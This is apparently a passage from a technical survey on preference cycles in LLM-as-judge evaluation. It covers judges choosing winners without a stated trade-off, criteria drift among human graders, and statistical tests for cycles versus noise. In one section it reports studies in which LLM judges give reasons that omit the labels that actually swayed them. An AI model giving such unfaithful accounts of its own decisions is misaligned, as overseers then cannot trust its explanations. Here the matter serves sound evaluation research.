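Reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, the responses for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. Under an explicit rule, it never picked a winner. They then removed the rule, asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, and left room for an explanation. The model now picked a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, and each time its own comparisons showed a conflict. In 119 presentations (29.8% of the total),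 it picked a winner without stating any premise that would resolve the conflict, and nearly half of these answers contained no prose. The instructions and the answer format changed together, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

A conflict between criteria can also disappear before the judge weighs them, if the judge marks the responses differently from other readers. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of real chatbot responses on which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness pulled in different directions. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 presentations. This did not break the rule, because its own marks showed no conflict in any of the 16. Qwen3.8-27B did the same in 35 of 46. The models may simply have assessed the responses differently from the raters. But if a judge had adjusted its marks to fit its chosen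 winner, an evaluator who logged both the marks and the verdicts would still not notice.

### Graders who revise their criteria

People also change their criteria while judging, and sometimes they know it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people grade a language model's attempts to pick out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that turns a user's criteria and grades into automatic checks.

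Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called the changes in criteria "criteria drift" and said that people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubted that more time would have led the participants to fixed criteria, because the participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced.

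The study was small, and it could not have found a cycle because participants graded outputs one at a time as good or bad. If people's criteria also drift during pairwise comparisons, their pooled choices could form a cycle, like those of the adviser who teaches in a different building each day.

Later studies have mostly examined LLM judges. A judge that receives each comparison in a fresh prompt has no memory of earlier ones, so it can't drift over time as the human graders did. How it weighs the criteria could still depend on the pair being compared.

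*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied trade-offs by having 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and correctness. Judges that disagreed about the winner still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of an attribute, excluding two judges with severe position bias. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a steady answer on insight found the first more insightful. Agreement was weaker on some important attributes, falling to 64.2% for factual accuracy.

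Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights differed considerably between judges but were nearly the same when estimated from separate halves of one judge's data. This counts against the idea that a judge's priorities change at random. It doesn't rule out changes from pair to pair, because the weights are averages over thousands of comparisons and predict only about 82% of the verdicts. The rest could come from chance, attributes missing from the list, or weights that depend on the pair.

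Some judges' verdicts are much less closely tied to their criteria. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the judge's own scores on each criterion explained 74% of the variation in its overall scores for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Each figure comes from the better-fitting of two formulas, one of which let the criteria interact. No fixed weighting of the listed criteria can explain most of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall scores, but the figure doesn't show whether the judge changed its weights, used an unlisted criterion or answered erratically.

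When judges differ, their majority verdicts can form a Condorcet cycle even if no judge changed criteria. An evaluator who pools their verdicts might then wrongly attribute the cycle to a change of criterion.

### Changing the criterion on purpose

Experimenters can reverse a judge's verdict by naming a different criterion. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, a 2025 paper on rankings tailored to individual users, Qwen3 models could pick either response in a pair, depending on the criterion in the prompt. They were clearly less accurate when that criterion favoured the response that most people liked less. The paper attributes this to training that had taught the models the majority's preferences. If so, a judge told to use one criterion may partly use another, and more so on some pairs than on others.

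Smaller changes to the prompt can also move a judge's marks. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project on about a dozen models. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, and 4 when it scored the same argument on several criteria together. In another test, a ranking of haiku changed substantially when Padolsey altered only the wording of the comparison prompt. Marks can therefore depend on how the evaluator asks for them, and when they do, fixed weights no longer rule out a cycle. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the same wording throughout, but the prompt also includes the other answer in the pair, which changes with each comparison.

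### Can the judge's stated reason settle it?

The reasons a judge gives with its verdicts may not reliably show whether its criterion changed. On TradeoffBench, GPT-6.1-sol stated a premise for resolving the conflict between criteria in 52 of its 176 picks. In 33 of these it counted criteria, in 12 it gave a reason tied to a particular criterion, and in 7 it stated that some advantages outweighed others. Taken literally, these reasons mean that the judge kept changing its rule. Yet in all 166 picks where the criteria split unevenly, it chose the response that won on more of them. A single rule would explain all 166 choices, and the different reasons may only be different ways of justifying them.

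A judge's stated reason can also leave out what swayed its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of responses, for example marking one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. Six LLM judges chose a response and gave a short reason each time. On creative writing, swapping the dates shifted Claude-3-Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Two judges mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points.

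Explanations may also change when the verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries with true labels, false labels, meaningless badges or no labels. When a false label left the verdict unchanged, they measured how far the explanation moved towards the label. They report that labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' rankings and explanations, but less so when judges had to write down their evidence on each criterion before choosing.

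Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet settle whether it changed criteria. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on the internal activity of 64 open-weight judges. These classifiers could recover human preferences even when the judge's own verdict was wrong. It remains unclear whether the judge had used that information, because a model can contain a signal about accuracy and still base its verdict on length.

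The objection that a stated reason may not be the real one is therefore serious, but Marioriyad and colleagues and Tapwal and colleagues tested labels that a judge should ignore. Reasons that cite a legitimate criterion, such as "B is more concise", might be more reliable. As with the label swaps, an evaluator could shorten an answer without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes. This would test the influence of brevity whatever reason the judge gives.

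### From a changed criterion to a cycle

None of these studies followed a judge through a cycle and showed that a different criterion decided each pair. The experiments show directly that naming another criterion can reverse a verdict, that judges pick winners even when the rubric gives no basis for one, and that they often don't say how they chose. The mathematics shows that a trade-off that changes from pair to pair can produce a cycle. It is an inference that judges make such changes unprompted and that these changes cause the cycles found in practice. Xu and colleagues (2025) make this inference in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* when they attribute some cycles to a judge's "latent comparison criteria".

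A direct test of the inference would start with three answers that a judge repeatedly places in a cycle. The experimenter would alter one criterion at a time to find which one decides each pair, then add an explicit trade-off rule, which should remove the cycle. Until someone runs this test, position bias remains a strong rival explanation, because it could account for much of what looked like a changing trade-off on TradeoffBench.

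## How many cycles would noise alone produce?

A judge with one criterion and one true score per item will still produce cycles if their choices are noisy. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The odds of picking A over C are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of about 69%. If the judge sees each pair once, the chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or about 11%. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, also about 11%. The three judgments therefore form a cycle about 22% of the time, even though the judge is more likely than not to pick A over B, B over C and A over C.

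The rate depends heavily on how far apart the items are.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C under Bradley–Terry | Cycles with one judgment per pair | Cycles with the majority of nine judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% | 12% |
| 70% | 84% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 94% | 7.5% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A raw cycle rate therefore mostly reflects how close the items are in quality. The same judge will look erratic on ten good essays and consistent on a mixture of good and terrible ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which describes a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports that 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable triples were cyclic, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It interprets GPT-4o's low rate as a sign of strong internal consistency. But a judge with one scale would produce these three rates if the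 better of two neighbouring answers won about 84%, 74% and 70% of the time, respectively.

The expected cycle rate also depends on which triples are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* classes a triple as untestable if one answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third can't then create a cycle. If these triples are excluded, coin flips produce cycles in 33% of the rest, compared with 25% of all triples.

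For any particular three items, noise around one scale has a ceiling. Let a, b and c be the rates at which the judge picks A over B, B over C and A over C, all at least 50%. If the three judgments are independent, the chance of a cycle is

ab(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − b)c.

The probability of a cycle never rises as c increases. Strong stochastic transitivity requires c to be at least the larger of a and b, and at that minimum the probability simplifies to c(1 − c), which is at most 25%. If a judge compares the same three items many times and cycles on half of the passes, independent errors around such a scale can't explain the result.

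The independence assumption may fail because, as Cattelan warns, several judgments by one person are often related. For example, a judge who draws a ranking at random and applies it to all three pairs never produces a cycle, even if every choice probability is 50%.

### The direction of a cycle

The loop rule implies that under Bradley–Terry, a cycle and its reverse are equally likely when the judge sees each pair once (the direction rule).

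If A is truly best and C worst, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A requires one wrong judgment, between the two items furthest apart. The reverse cycle requires two wrong judgments, both between neighbours in the ranking.

The direction of the observed cycles can reveal a real cycle that the overall rate would hide. In the earlier example, where each item beats the next 60% of the time, single passes produce a cycle 28% of the time, only slightly more often than the 22% from noise. But cycles in one direction are more than three times as common as cycles in the other.

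The evaluator has to count the cycles in each direction over repeated passes through the same three items. We learn nothing from pooling different triples whose items are labelled arbitrarily. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, show that when items are drawn at random from a population, both directions have the same expected count whatever the judge's preferences.

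An imbalance also rules out only Bradley–Terry, because other kinds of noise around one ordering can cause it. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya discuss a model in which the better item wins with the same probability p however large the gap. The cycle rate is then p(1 − p). With p at 90%, the rate is 9% instead of Bradley–Terry's 2%, and one direction is nine times as common as the other. Under the Thurstone model, neighbours that win 90% of the time give a cycle rate of about 1.4%, and the direction with two small upsets is more than twice as common as the other.

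A fixed error rate is a convenient assumption for software that cleans up preference data. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) relies on it for the guarantees of a method that filters an LLM judge's preferences, and also assumes that most cycles come from random error. The paper acknowledges that real judges make more errors on some comparisons than on others, and that the method may discard valid preferences when cycles are genuine.

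### Repeating each comparison

If the judge compares each pair nine times and the evaluator records the majority, an item preferred in 60% of single comparisons wins about 73% of the time, and one preferred in 69% wins about 89% of the time. This lowers the cycle rate in the opening example from 22% to about 12%.

If the cycle is real, repetition raises the cycle rate instead. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Taking the majority of nine comparisons for each pair raises the rate from 28% to about 41%. If the three items are exactly tied, the rate stays at 25% for any odd number of comparisons per pair, because each majority is still a coin flip.

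The direction rule holds only approximately for majorities. In the example, 5.8% of passes give the cycle with one large upset and 6.3% give the cycle with two small ones. With 101 judgments per pair, cycles occur less than 0.1% of the time, but nearly all of them have two small upsets. An evaluator who uses the direction rule should therefore keep the individual judgments as well as the majorities.

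### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith showed in 1940 how to count circular triads from each item's number of wins, which avoids checking every triple by hand. The method assumes that the judge compares every pair once and never calls a tie.

In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, while in a circular triad each item wins once. An item with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so summing this over all items gives the number of triples without a cycle. Subtracting that sum from the total number of triples among n items, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, gives the number of circular triads. Kułakowski (2017) sets out the same proof step by step in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*.

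Suppose a judge compares five answers and follows the order A, B, C, D, E, except for picking E over A.

| Answer | Beats | Wins | Pairs of answers beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Five answers form ten triples. In seven of them, one answer beats both others, so the other three are circular: ABE, ACE and ADE.

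The coefficient of consistency compares this count with the largest possible count:

coefficient = 1 − (circular triads / maximum circular triads).

The maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. For five items it is 5, which happens when every item wins twice. The judge above therefore scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

This is a low score for a single odd verdict. Reversing the verdict on E and A would remove all three triads. If the odd verdict had been on C and D instead, there would be no circular triads, because the verdicts would fit the order A, B, D, C, E. So the coefficient depends on which verdicts are odd as well as how many. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, observed that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing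 for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, say the count is also a weak basis for a formal test.

The original formula doesn't work when ties are allowed. Kułakowski also counts a triple as inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Four items without ties can have at most two circular triads, but with ties all four triples can be inconsistent under this broader definition. Putting a count of four into the original formula gives a coefficient of −1, even though the judgments contain no cycle.

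### More items, different coefficients

A coefficient means little without the number of items. If a judge flips a coin for every pair, a quarter of the triples will be circular on average, but the expected coefficient falls from 0.75 for three items to 0.5 for five, 0.25 for ten and 0.09 for thirty. The judge above who made one odd verdict scored below the 0.5 expected from coin flips with five items.

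*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two influences by writing the coefficient as 1 minus the product of the share of circular triples and a factor that depends only on the number of items. The factor is 2 for five items and approaches 4 as the number of items grows. If 10% of triples are circular, the coefficient is 0.8 for five items and close to 0.6 for several hundred.

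The share of circular triples may change as items are added. Pokharel and colleagues consider a Bradley–Terry judge and items spaced evenly along a scale, which gets longer as items are added. Nearly all cycles come from items that are close together. The number of triples of nearby items grows in proportion to the number of items, while the total number of triples grows with the cube of that number, so the coefficient approaches 1. In one of their simulations, the judge picks the better of two neighbours only 57% of the time, yet the coefficient for 30 items is about 0.86. For five items with the same spacing, it would average about 0.57.

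In Pokharel and colleagues' experiments with LLM judges, the share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew. They conclude that the judges' noise doesn't depend on the gap between items as it would under Bradley–Terry. This doesn't follow, because they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from one set of comparisons. A triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole set, so the expected share stays constant for any judge, including one who follows Bradley–Terry. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's formula also gives a constant share when items come from a fixed population.

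In large sets, even the share of circular triples doesn't distinguish guessing from systematic cycles. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe three equal groups of items that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, with coin flips deciding contests within a group. On average, a quarter of all triples are circular, the same share as when coin flips decide every contest. A quarter is also the most any judge can reach when the number of items is very large.

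### The same cycle every time

Pokharel and colleagues distinguish consistency within a run from stability across runs. A run is one pass through the comparisons, followed by a method that turns the results into a ranking. Each combination is possible:

| | Same ranking in every run | Different rankings across runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Few or no cycles** | The judge follows one fixed order | The judge draws a new random order for each run |
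| **Many cycles** | The judge repeats the same cycles | The judge makes fresh errors |

A judge who repeats the same cycles can produce the same final ranking every time, so checking whether the ranking is stable won't reveal the cycles. If the judge's errors are independent across runs, the cycles will mostly involve different items each time.

Pokharel and colleagues measure stability with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In simulations with a coefficient of 0.5, tau between two runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to about 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons.

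They then tested three small open-weight models on real priority decisions. The models compared people within four groups, three of households seeking homeless services in St. Louis (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) and one of 500 patients from a Boston emergency department. Each run covered a random 40% of the pairs. In all four groups, Llama had the highest coefficient and Qwen had the most stable rankings. For families, Llama's coefficient was 0.87 and its tau 0.88, while Qwen's were 0.79 and 0.93. For emergency patients, the difference in stability was negligible, with a tau of about 0.90 for all three models.

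The behaviour differs less than these coefficients suggest. With hundreds of items, 0.87 means that about 3% of triples are circular, and 0.79 means about 5%. The two runs also sampled different pairs, so some of the disagreement that tau measures between the rankings would have appeared even if the models had answered every repeated question identically.

Pokharel and colleagues advise that collecting more data won't fix the problem if the coefficient is low. This is right if "more data" means comparing more pairs once each, or if the judge repeats the same cycles. But if the cycles come from chance, repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer will remove many of them.

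### Noise at temperature zero

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable option, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same verdict. A majority vote over nine runs is then no more reliable than a single run.

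Such a judge is still noisy in a useful sense, because details that shouldn't matter can change its verdict. An evaluator can reword the question, swap the order of the two items, or change their labels. The choice probability p(A,B) is then the share of these equivalent prompts on which the judge picks A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used four wordings and both orders for each pair, with random labels for the items. Cycles remained in their data after these controls, though they note that researchers usually treat cycles as sampling noise around a single ordering.

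A cycle that reappears every time under one fixed prompt may still be noise. If three answers are almost equally good, small quirks in the prompt's wording can decide each pair, and the verdicts will sometimes form a cycle. At temperature zero, the judge will repeat that cycle on every run. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning might break it, but a cycle that comes from the criteria should survive.

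Position bias can cause cycles separately from chance and the criteria. Unlike chance, it pushes verdicts in a predictable direction, and being shown first doesn't make an answer better, so it isn't a criterion either. Suppose three answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. If the evaluator shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, each answer beats the next 60% of the time. This is the same pattern as the real cycle described earlier, including its imbalance between directions. More repetitions in the same order would only make the false cycle look more convincing.

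If the evaluator instead shows A first against both B and C, and B first against C, the same bias makes A look best and C worst, without producing a cycle in the choice probabilities. Showing every pair equally often in both orders brings all three rates back to 50%.

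## How can one test whether cycles are more than noise?

To test whether a cycle is more than noise, one has to specify the kind of noise. Errors might be equally likely everywhere on one scale, or much more common for some items than for others, and the same data can rule out one kind and fit the other. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticize a numerical index that Kalenscher and colleagues used to identify people with intransitive preferences, because it isn't based on any model of how people choose. They reclassify the participants in that study by testing two explicit hypotheses, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings.

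### Five hypotheses, from strictest to loosest

| Hypothesis | Restriction on the choice probabilities | What follows if the data reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | The log-odds round every loop sum to zero | Score differences on the logistic curve don't explain the choices. There may still be one scale and no cycle. |
| One scale with equal noise | Strong stochastic transitivity | The noise differs between comparisons, or there is no single scale. There may still be no cycle. |
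| One order with any noise | Weak stochastic transitivity | The choice probabilities contain a cycle. Its cause is still open. |
| A mixture of orderings | The three probabilities round any loop of three items sum to at most 2 | The judge doesn't draw a ranking at random without regard to the pair. |
| A trade-off that depends on the pair | None | No choice probabilities can reject it. |

Bradley–Terry implies strong stochastic transitivity, which implies weak stochastic transitivity. Evidence against the weak form therefore counts against all three.

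Mixtures of orderings have no single place in this sequence because, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes, neither weak stochastic transitivity nor a mixture implies the other. The 60% cycle fits a mixture but violates weak stochastic transitivity, while the adviser's rates of 90%, 90% and 70% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but don't fit a mixture.

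An intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, connects the two. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, it requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. Then p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) can't exceed the larger rate, so it is at most 1, and the triangle inequality holds. With up to five items, any table that satisfies this condition therefore fits some mixture.

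The last row of the table has no restriction because a judge whose trade-off can change with every pair can produce any rates, including perfectly transitive ones. The evaluator can support this explanation only by ruling out others, some of which, such as position bias, aren't in the table.

### A likelihood-ratio test by hand

Suppose a judge compares each of three pairs 100 times, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A 60 times each. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable these results are under two models, one that gives each pair its own win rate and the Bradley–Terry model.

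1. If each pair has its own rate, the best-fitting rates are the observed ones, 60% each.
2. Under Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting scores reproduce each item's total number of wins. Every item has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three scores are equal and every rate is 50%.
3. For each pair, the logarithm of the probability is higher under the free rates by 60 × log(0.6/0.5) + 40 × log(0.4/0.5), which is 10.94 − 8.93, or about 2.01.
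4. The three pairs together give 6.04. The test statistic is twice this, or about 12.1.
5. The free description has three rates. Bradley–Terry has two free scores, because only differences between scores matter. The test therefore has 3 − 2 = 1 degree of freedom.

If Bradley–Terry were true, a statistic with one degree of freedom would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 12.1 about 0.05% of the time, so the evaluator can reject the model (p ≈ 0.0005).

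With 20 judgments per pair, split 12 to 8, the statistic is only about 2.4. Chance alone would produce a value that large about 12% of the time, so the evaluator can't conclude that there is a cycle or that there isn't one. If the true rates are 60%, a test at the 5% level would reject Bradley–Terry only about a third of the time with 20 judgments per pair, and 80% of the time with about 65.

The test assumes that the judgments are independent. Counting each of the 20 judgments five times would make the split 60 to 40 and the statistic 12.1 without adding any information. Sending the same prompt repeatedly to a language model at temperature zero produces such copies.

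### Testing for a cycle itself

The p-value of 0.0005 counts against Bradley–Terry. The evidence for a cycle is weaker, because looser hypotheses can fit the data better. The next table repeats the calculation for each hypothesis, using the best-fitting rates it permits for A over B, B over C and C over A. The last column gives the statistic for a stronger cycle, in which each item beats the next 70 times out of 100.

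| Hypothesis | Best permitted rates for the 60% cycle | Statistic, 60% cycle | Statistic, 70% cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.1 | 49.4 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Just under 50%, 60%, just under 50% | 8.1 | 32.9 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 60%, 60%, just under 50% | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Mixture of orderings | 60%, 60%, 60% | 0 | 1.5 |

Changing only one of the three rates can restore weak stochastic transitivity, so the evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest pair. A judge with the order A, B, C could pick C over A almost half the time. The p-value is therefore the chance that a fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 100 tosses, which is about 0.028. This is still evidence of a cycle, but much weaker than a p-value of 0.0005. With 12 wins out of 20, the same calculation gives about 0.25.

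A mixture of orderings is much harder to reject. No number of judgments will rule it out if the rates stay at 60%, because a mixture can produce those rates exactly. Even the 70% cycle, whose probabilities sum to 2.1, gives a p-value of only about 0.11 with 100 judgments per pair. The evaluator would need nearly 180 per pair to reach 0.05.

Studies often have far fewer choices per pair. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, collected 15 choices for each of the ten pairs among five items. It checked the triangle inequalities and used specialised software, QTEST, where the observed rates violated them. Each item in a three-item cycle would have to beat the next about 12 of the 15 times before one person's choices counted clearly against a mixture. A fit to the mixture model at this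 sample size therefore does not rule out weaker cycles from other sources.

An evaluator can also report how uncertain the classification of a triple is. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between odours, sampled 10,000 sets of preference values within the measurement error for each triple and counted how often the triple was strongly, moderately or weakly transitive, or intransitive. These counts are more informative than a single label when a preference rate is close to 50%.

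### One scale can fail the strong test

A judge who uses only one criterion can still violate strong stochastic transitivity, as a counterexample shows.

Suppose the judge has one scale of quality, but the impression each item makes varies from one comparison to the next. The impressions are independent and normally distributed. For example, A might be an experimental short story that seems brilliant on one reading and tiresome on another, while B and C are conventional stories.

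| Item | Average quality | Standard deviation of the impression |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 |

How often one item beats another depends on the difference between their averages divided by their combined spread, which is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For A against B this ratio is 0.5/3.00, or about 0.17, so under the normal curve A wins about 57% of the time. For B against C it is 0.5/0.14, or about 3.5, so B wins almost every time. For A against C it is 1/3.00, or about 0.33, so A wins about 63% of the time.

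B nearly always beats C, so strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often. A beats C far less often than that, so the condition fails. But there is no cycle, because A still beats both B and C more than half the time, and the judge has used only one scale throughout.

The likelihood-ratio test can't separate this judge from one with a cycle. If the judge compares each pair 100 times and the results match these rates, the statistic against Bradley–Terry is about 58, almost five times the value for the 60% cycle. A large statistic means Bradley–Terry fits badly, and unequal noise can make it fit worse than a real cycle does. To claim a cycle, the evaluator has to test weak stochastic transitivity, which these data don't violate.

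### Tests for many items

With 30 items there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The evaluator can test all the triples together by fitting one score per item and checking whether the remaining errors are larger than chance would produce. The degrees of freedom equal the number of pairs compared minus the number of free scores, which is one less than the number of items, so here there are 435 − 29 = 406.

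Singh and Davidov develop such lack-of-fit tests for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game. They choose the scores that best predict the average margins, then calculate

sum over pairs of: number of comparisons × (average margin − difference in scores)².

If the scores explain everything, this sum contains only noise. Simulating data with no cyclic component shows how large the sum should be in that case. The test requires the compared pairs to contain at least one loop. If they form a chain or a branching tree, some set of scores reproduces every average exactly, so the test cannot detect anything.

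Singh and Davidov compared their test with the Kendall–Smith test, which takes the majority result for each pair and counts circular triads. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built two overlapping cycles into four of the items. The Kendall–Smith test detected that a single scale did not fit in 7.8% of simulations. A version that used the size of each majority detected this in 49.6%, and their own test in 81.8%. The count of circular triads performs poorly because it ignores the size of each majority and examines each triple separately, so chance cycles elsewhere can hide the real ones. An unremarkable number of circular triads is therefore poor evidence that one scale is enough.

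Concentrating comparisons on a few pairs is sometimes better than spreading them evenly. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons each and most had between none and five. The test on all pairs detected a cycle only 10.7% of the time. When Singh and Davidov used only the residuals from the well-sampled pairs, which included the cycle, they detected it 67.8% of the time.

Singh and Davidov's tests have two limits when applied to LLM judges and human raters. First, the tests need the margin of each preference, but most of these judges only pick a winner. Singh and Davidov sketch a version for Bradley–Terry data, but they say it doesn't properly account for the binary outcomes and isn't fully satisfactory. Second, a rejection shows that the data have a cyclic component, a part that no set of scores can reproduce, but data can have this component without containing a cycle.

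Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show how large the cyclic component must be to produce a cycle. Suppose three items are spaced one unit apart on a scale, so the expected margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Now add a cyclic component of size β that favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The margins become 1 + β, 1 + β and 2 − β. Any β above zero is inconsistent with a model that gives each item a single score. Strong transitivity fails once β exceeds 0.5, but a cycle appears only when β exceeds 2. For any β between 0 and 2, a large enough sample will therefore reject the single-score model even though the order A, B, C is still correct.

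### How small a departure can one detect?

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, ask how far choice probabilities must be from Bradley–Terry before any test can reliably detect the difference. They score a test by adding its highest false-alarm rate when Bradley–Terry is true to its highest miss rate when the probabilities are at least a given distance from Bradley–Terry. A minimax test minimizes this sum.

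If every pair among n items has k comparisons, the smallest misfit a test can detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where misfit is roughly the typical gap between the actual choice probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. Quadrupling the comparisons per pair halves the smallest detectable misfit. Quadrupling the number of items has the same effect, provided that the misfit is spread across the larger set.

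If only three items form a cycle and every other pair follows Bradley–Terry, the cycle becomes harder to detect as the evaluator adds items, even though the total number of judgments grows. With n items, the typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the detectable gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Singh and Davidov show a matching result for margins, where their general test misses the cycles if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of items.

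The theory doesn't give a usable cut-off for a particular dataset, so Makur and Singh obtain one by shuffling the data. They find a loop of results in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, and reverse it. Under Bradley–Terry both directions are equally likely, so after many reversals the data look as if they came from that model. They recalculate the statistic after each round of shuffling and use as the cut-off the value that only 5% of the shuffled datasets exceed.

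Two sports datasets show how Bradley–Terry can fail for reasons unrelated to cycles. Makur and Singh tested the model on one-day cricket matches among eight national teams between 1999 and 2017, and the statistic exceeded the cut-off for most of the periods they tried. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which their version of Bradley–Terry excludes. For American football, the model fitted the most recent few seasons well but failed over longer periods, and they suggest that the teams' strengths had changed. In pairwise judgments, position bias is similar to home advantage, and drift in a judge's standards is similar to changes in team strength.

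Choosing the wrong curve can also cause a rejection. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) extend the test to models that use other curves to convert score differences into win rates, and find the same 1/√(nk) limit when all pairs have comparisons. But the evaluator has to specify the curve, so after a rejection, a model with a different curve might still fit.

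### Cycles picked out after the fact

The p-values above assume that the evaluator chose the items before seeing the results. But evaluators often search a table for a striking cycle and then test it. Ten items contain 120 triples. If a judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly and the evaluator tests every triple at the 5% level, about six will look significant. With thirty items, about 200 will.

A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of triples searched. Ten items contain 120 triples, so if the evaluator picked the 60% cycle with 100 judgments per pair from ten items, its p-value rises from 0.0005 to about 0.06, and the cycle is no longer clear evidence against Bradley–Terry. The correction has to count every triple the evaluator could have picked, including those never formally tested.

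It is better to test cycles found in one set of judgments by collecting new judgments on the same items. The original preference rates will usually exaggerate a cycle, because the evaluator chose it for being extreme. If chance produced the cycle, the new rates should move back towards an ordinary ranking.

Singh and Davidov's analysis of American professional basketball shows that the teams responsible for misfit often changed from one season to the next. A model with one score per team failed to fit the results in each of the nine seasons they tested, with a p-value below 0.001 in eight of them. They then identified the teams involved in cycles in each season and tested for misfit among the same teams in the next season. For six of the eight pairs of consecutive seasons, the test rejected the one-score model at the 5% level in less than a third of resampled datasets.

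Researchers who have good reason to suspect particular items can make a test much more powerful by naming them in advance. In one simulation, Singh and Davidov's general test detected three weak cycles 37% of the time, while a test aimed at the correct triples detected them 71% of the time. But a test aimed at the wrong triples can be much less powerful than the general test. With stronger cycles, it succeeded in only 35% of simulations, compared with 99.6% for the general test.

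When the judge compares each pair only once, Singh and Davidov's method requires the evaluator to name the items suspected of forming cycles. Without repeats, the evaluator can't separate noise from misfit, so they estimate the noise from the other items, which they assume have no cycles. The test is still weak if many pairs are missing. With six suspected items in a set of 200 and single comparisons for a random half of the pairs, it detected the cycles 42% of the time.

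### Experimental checks

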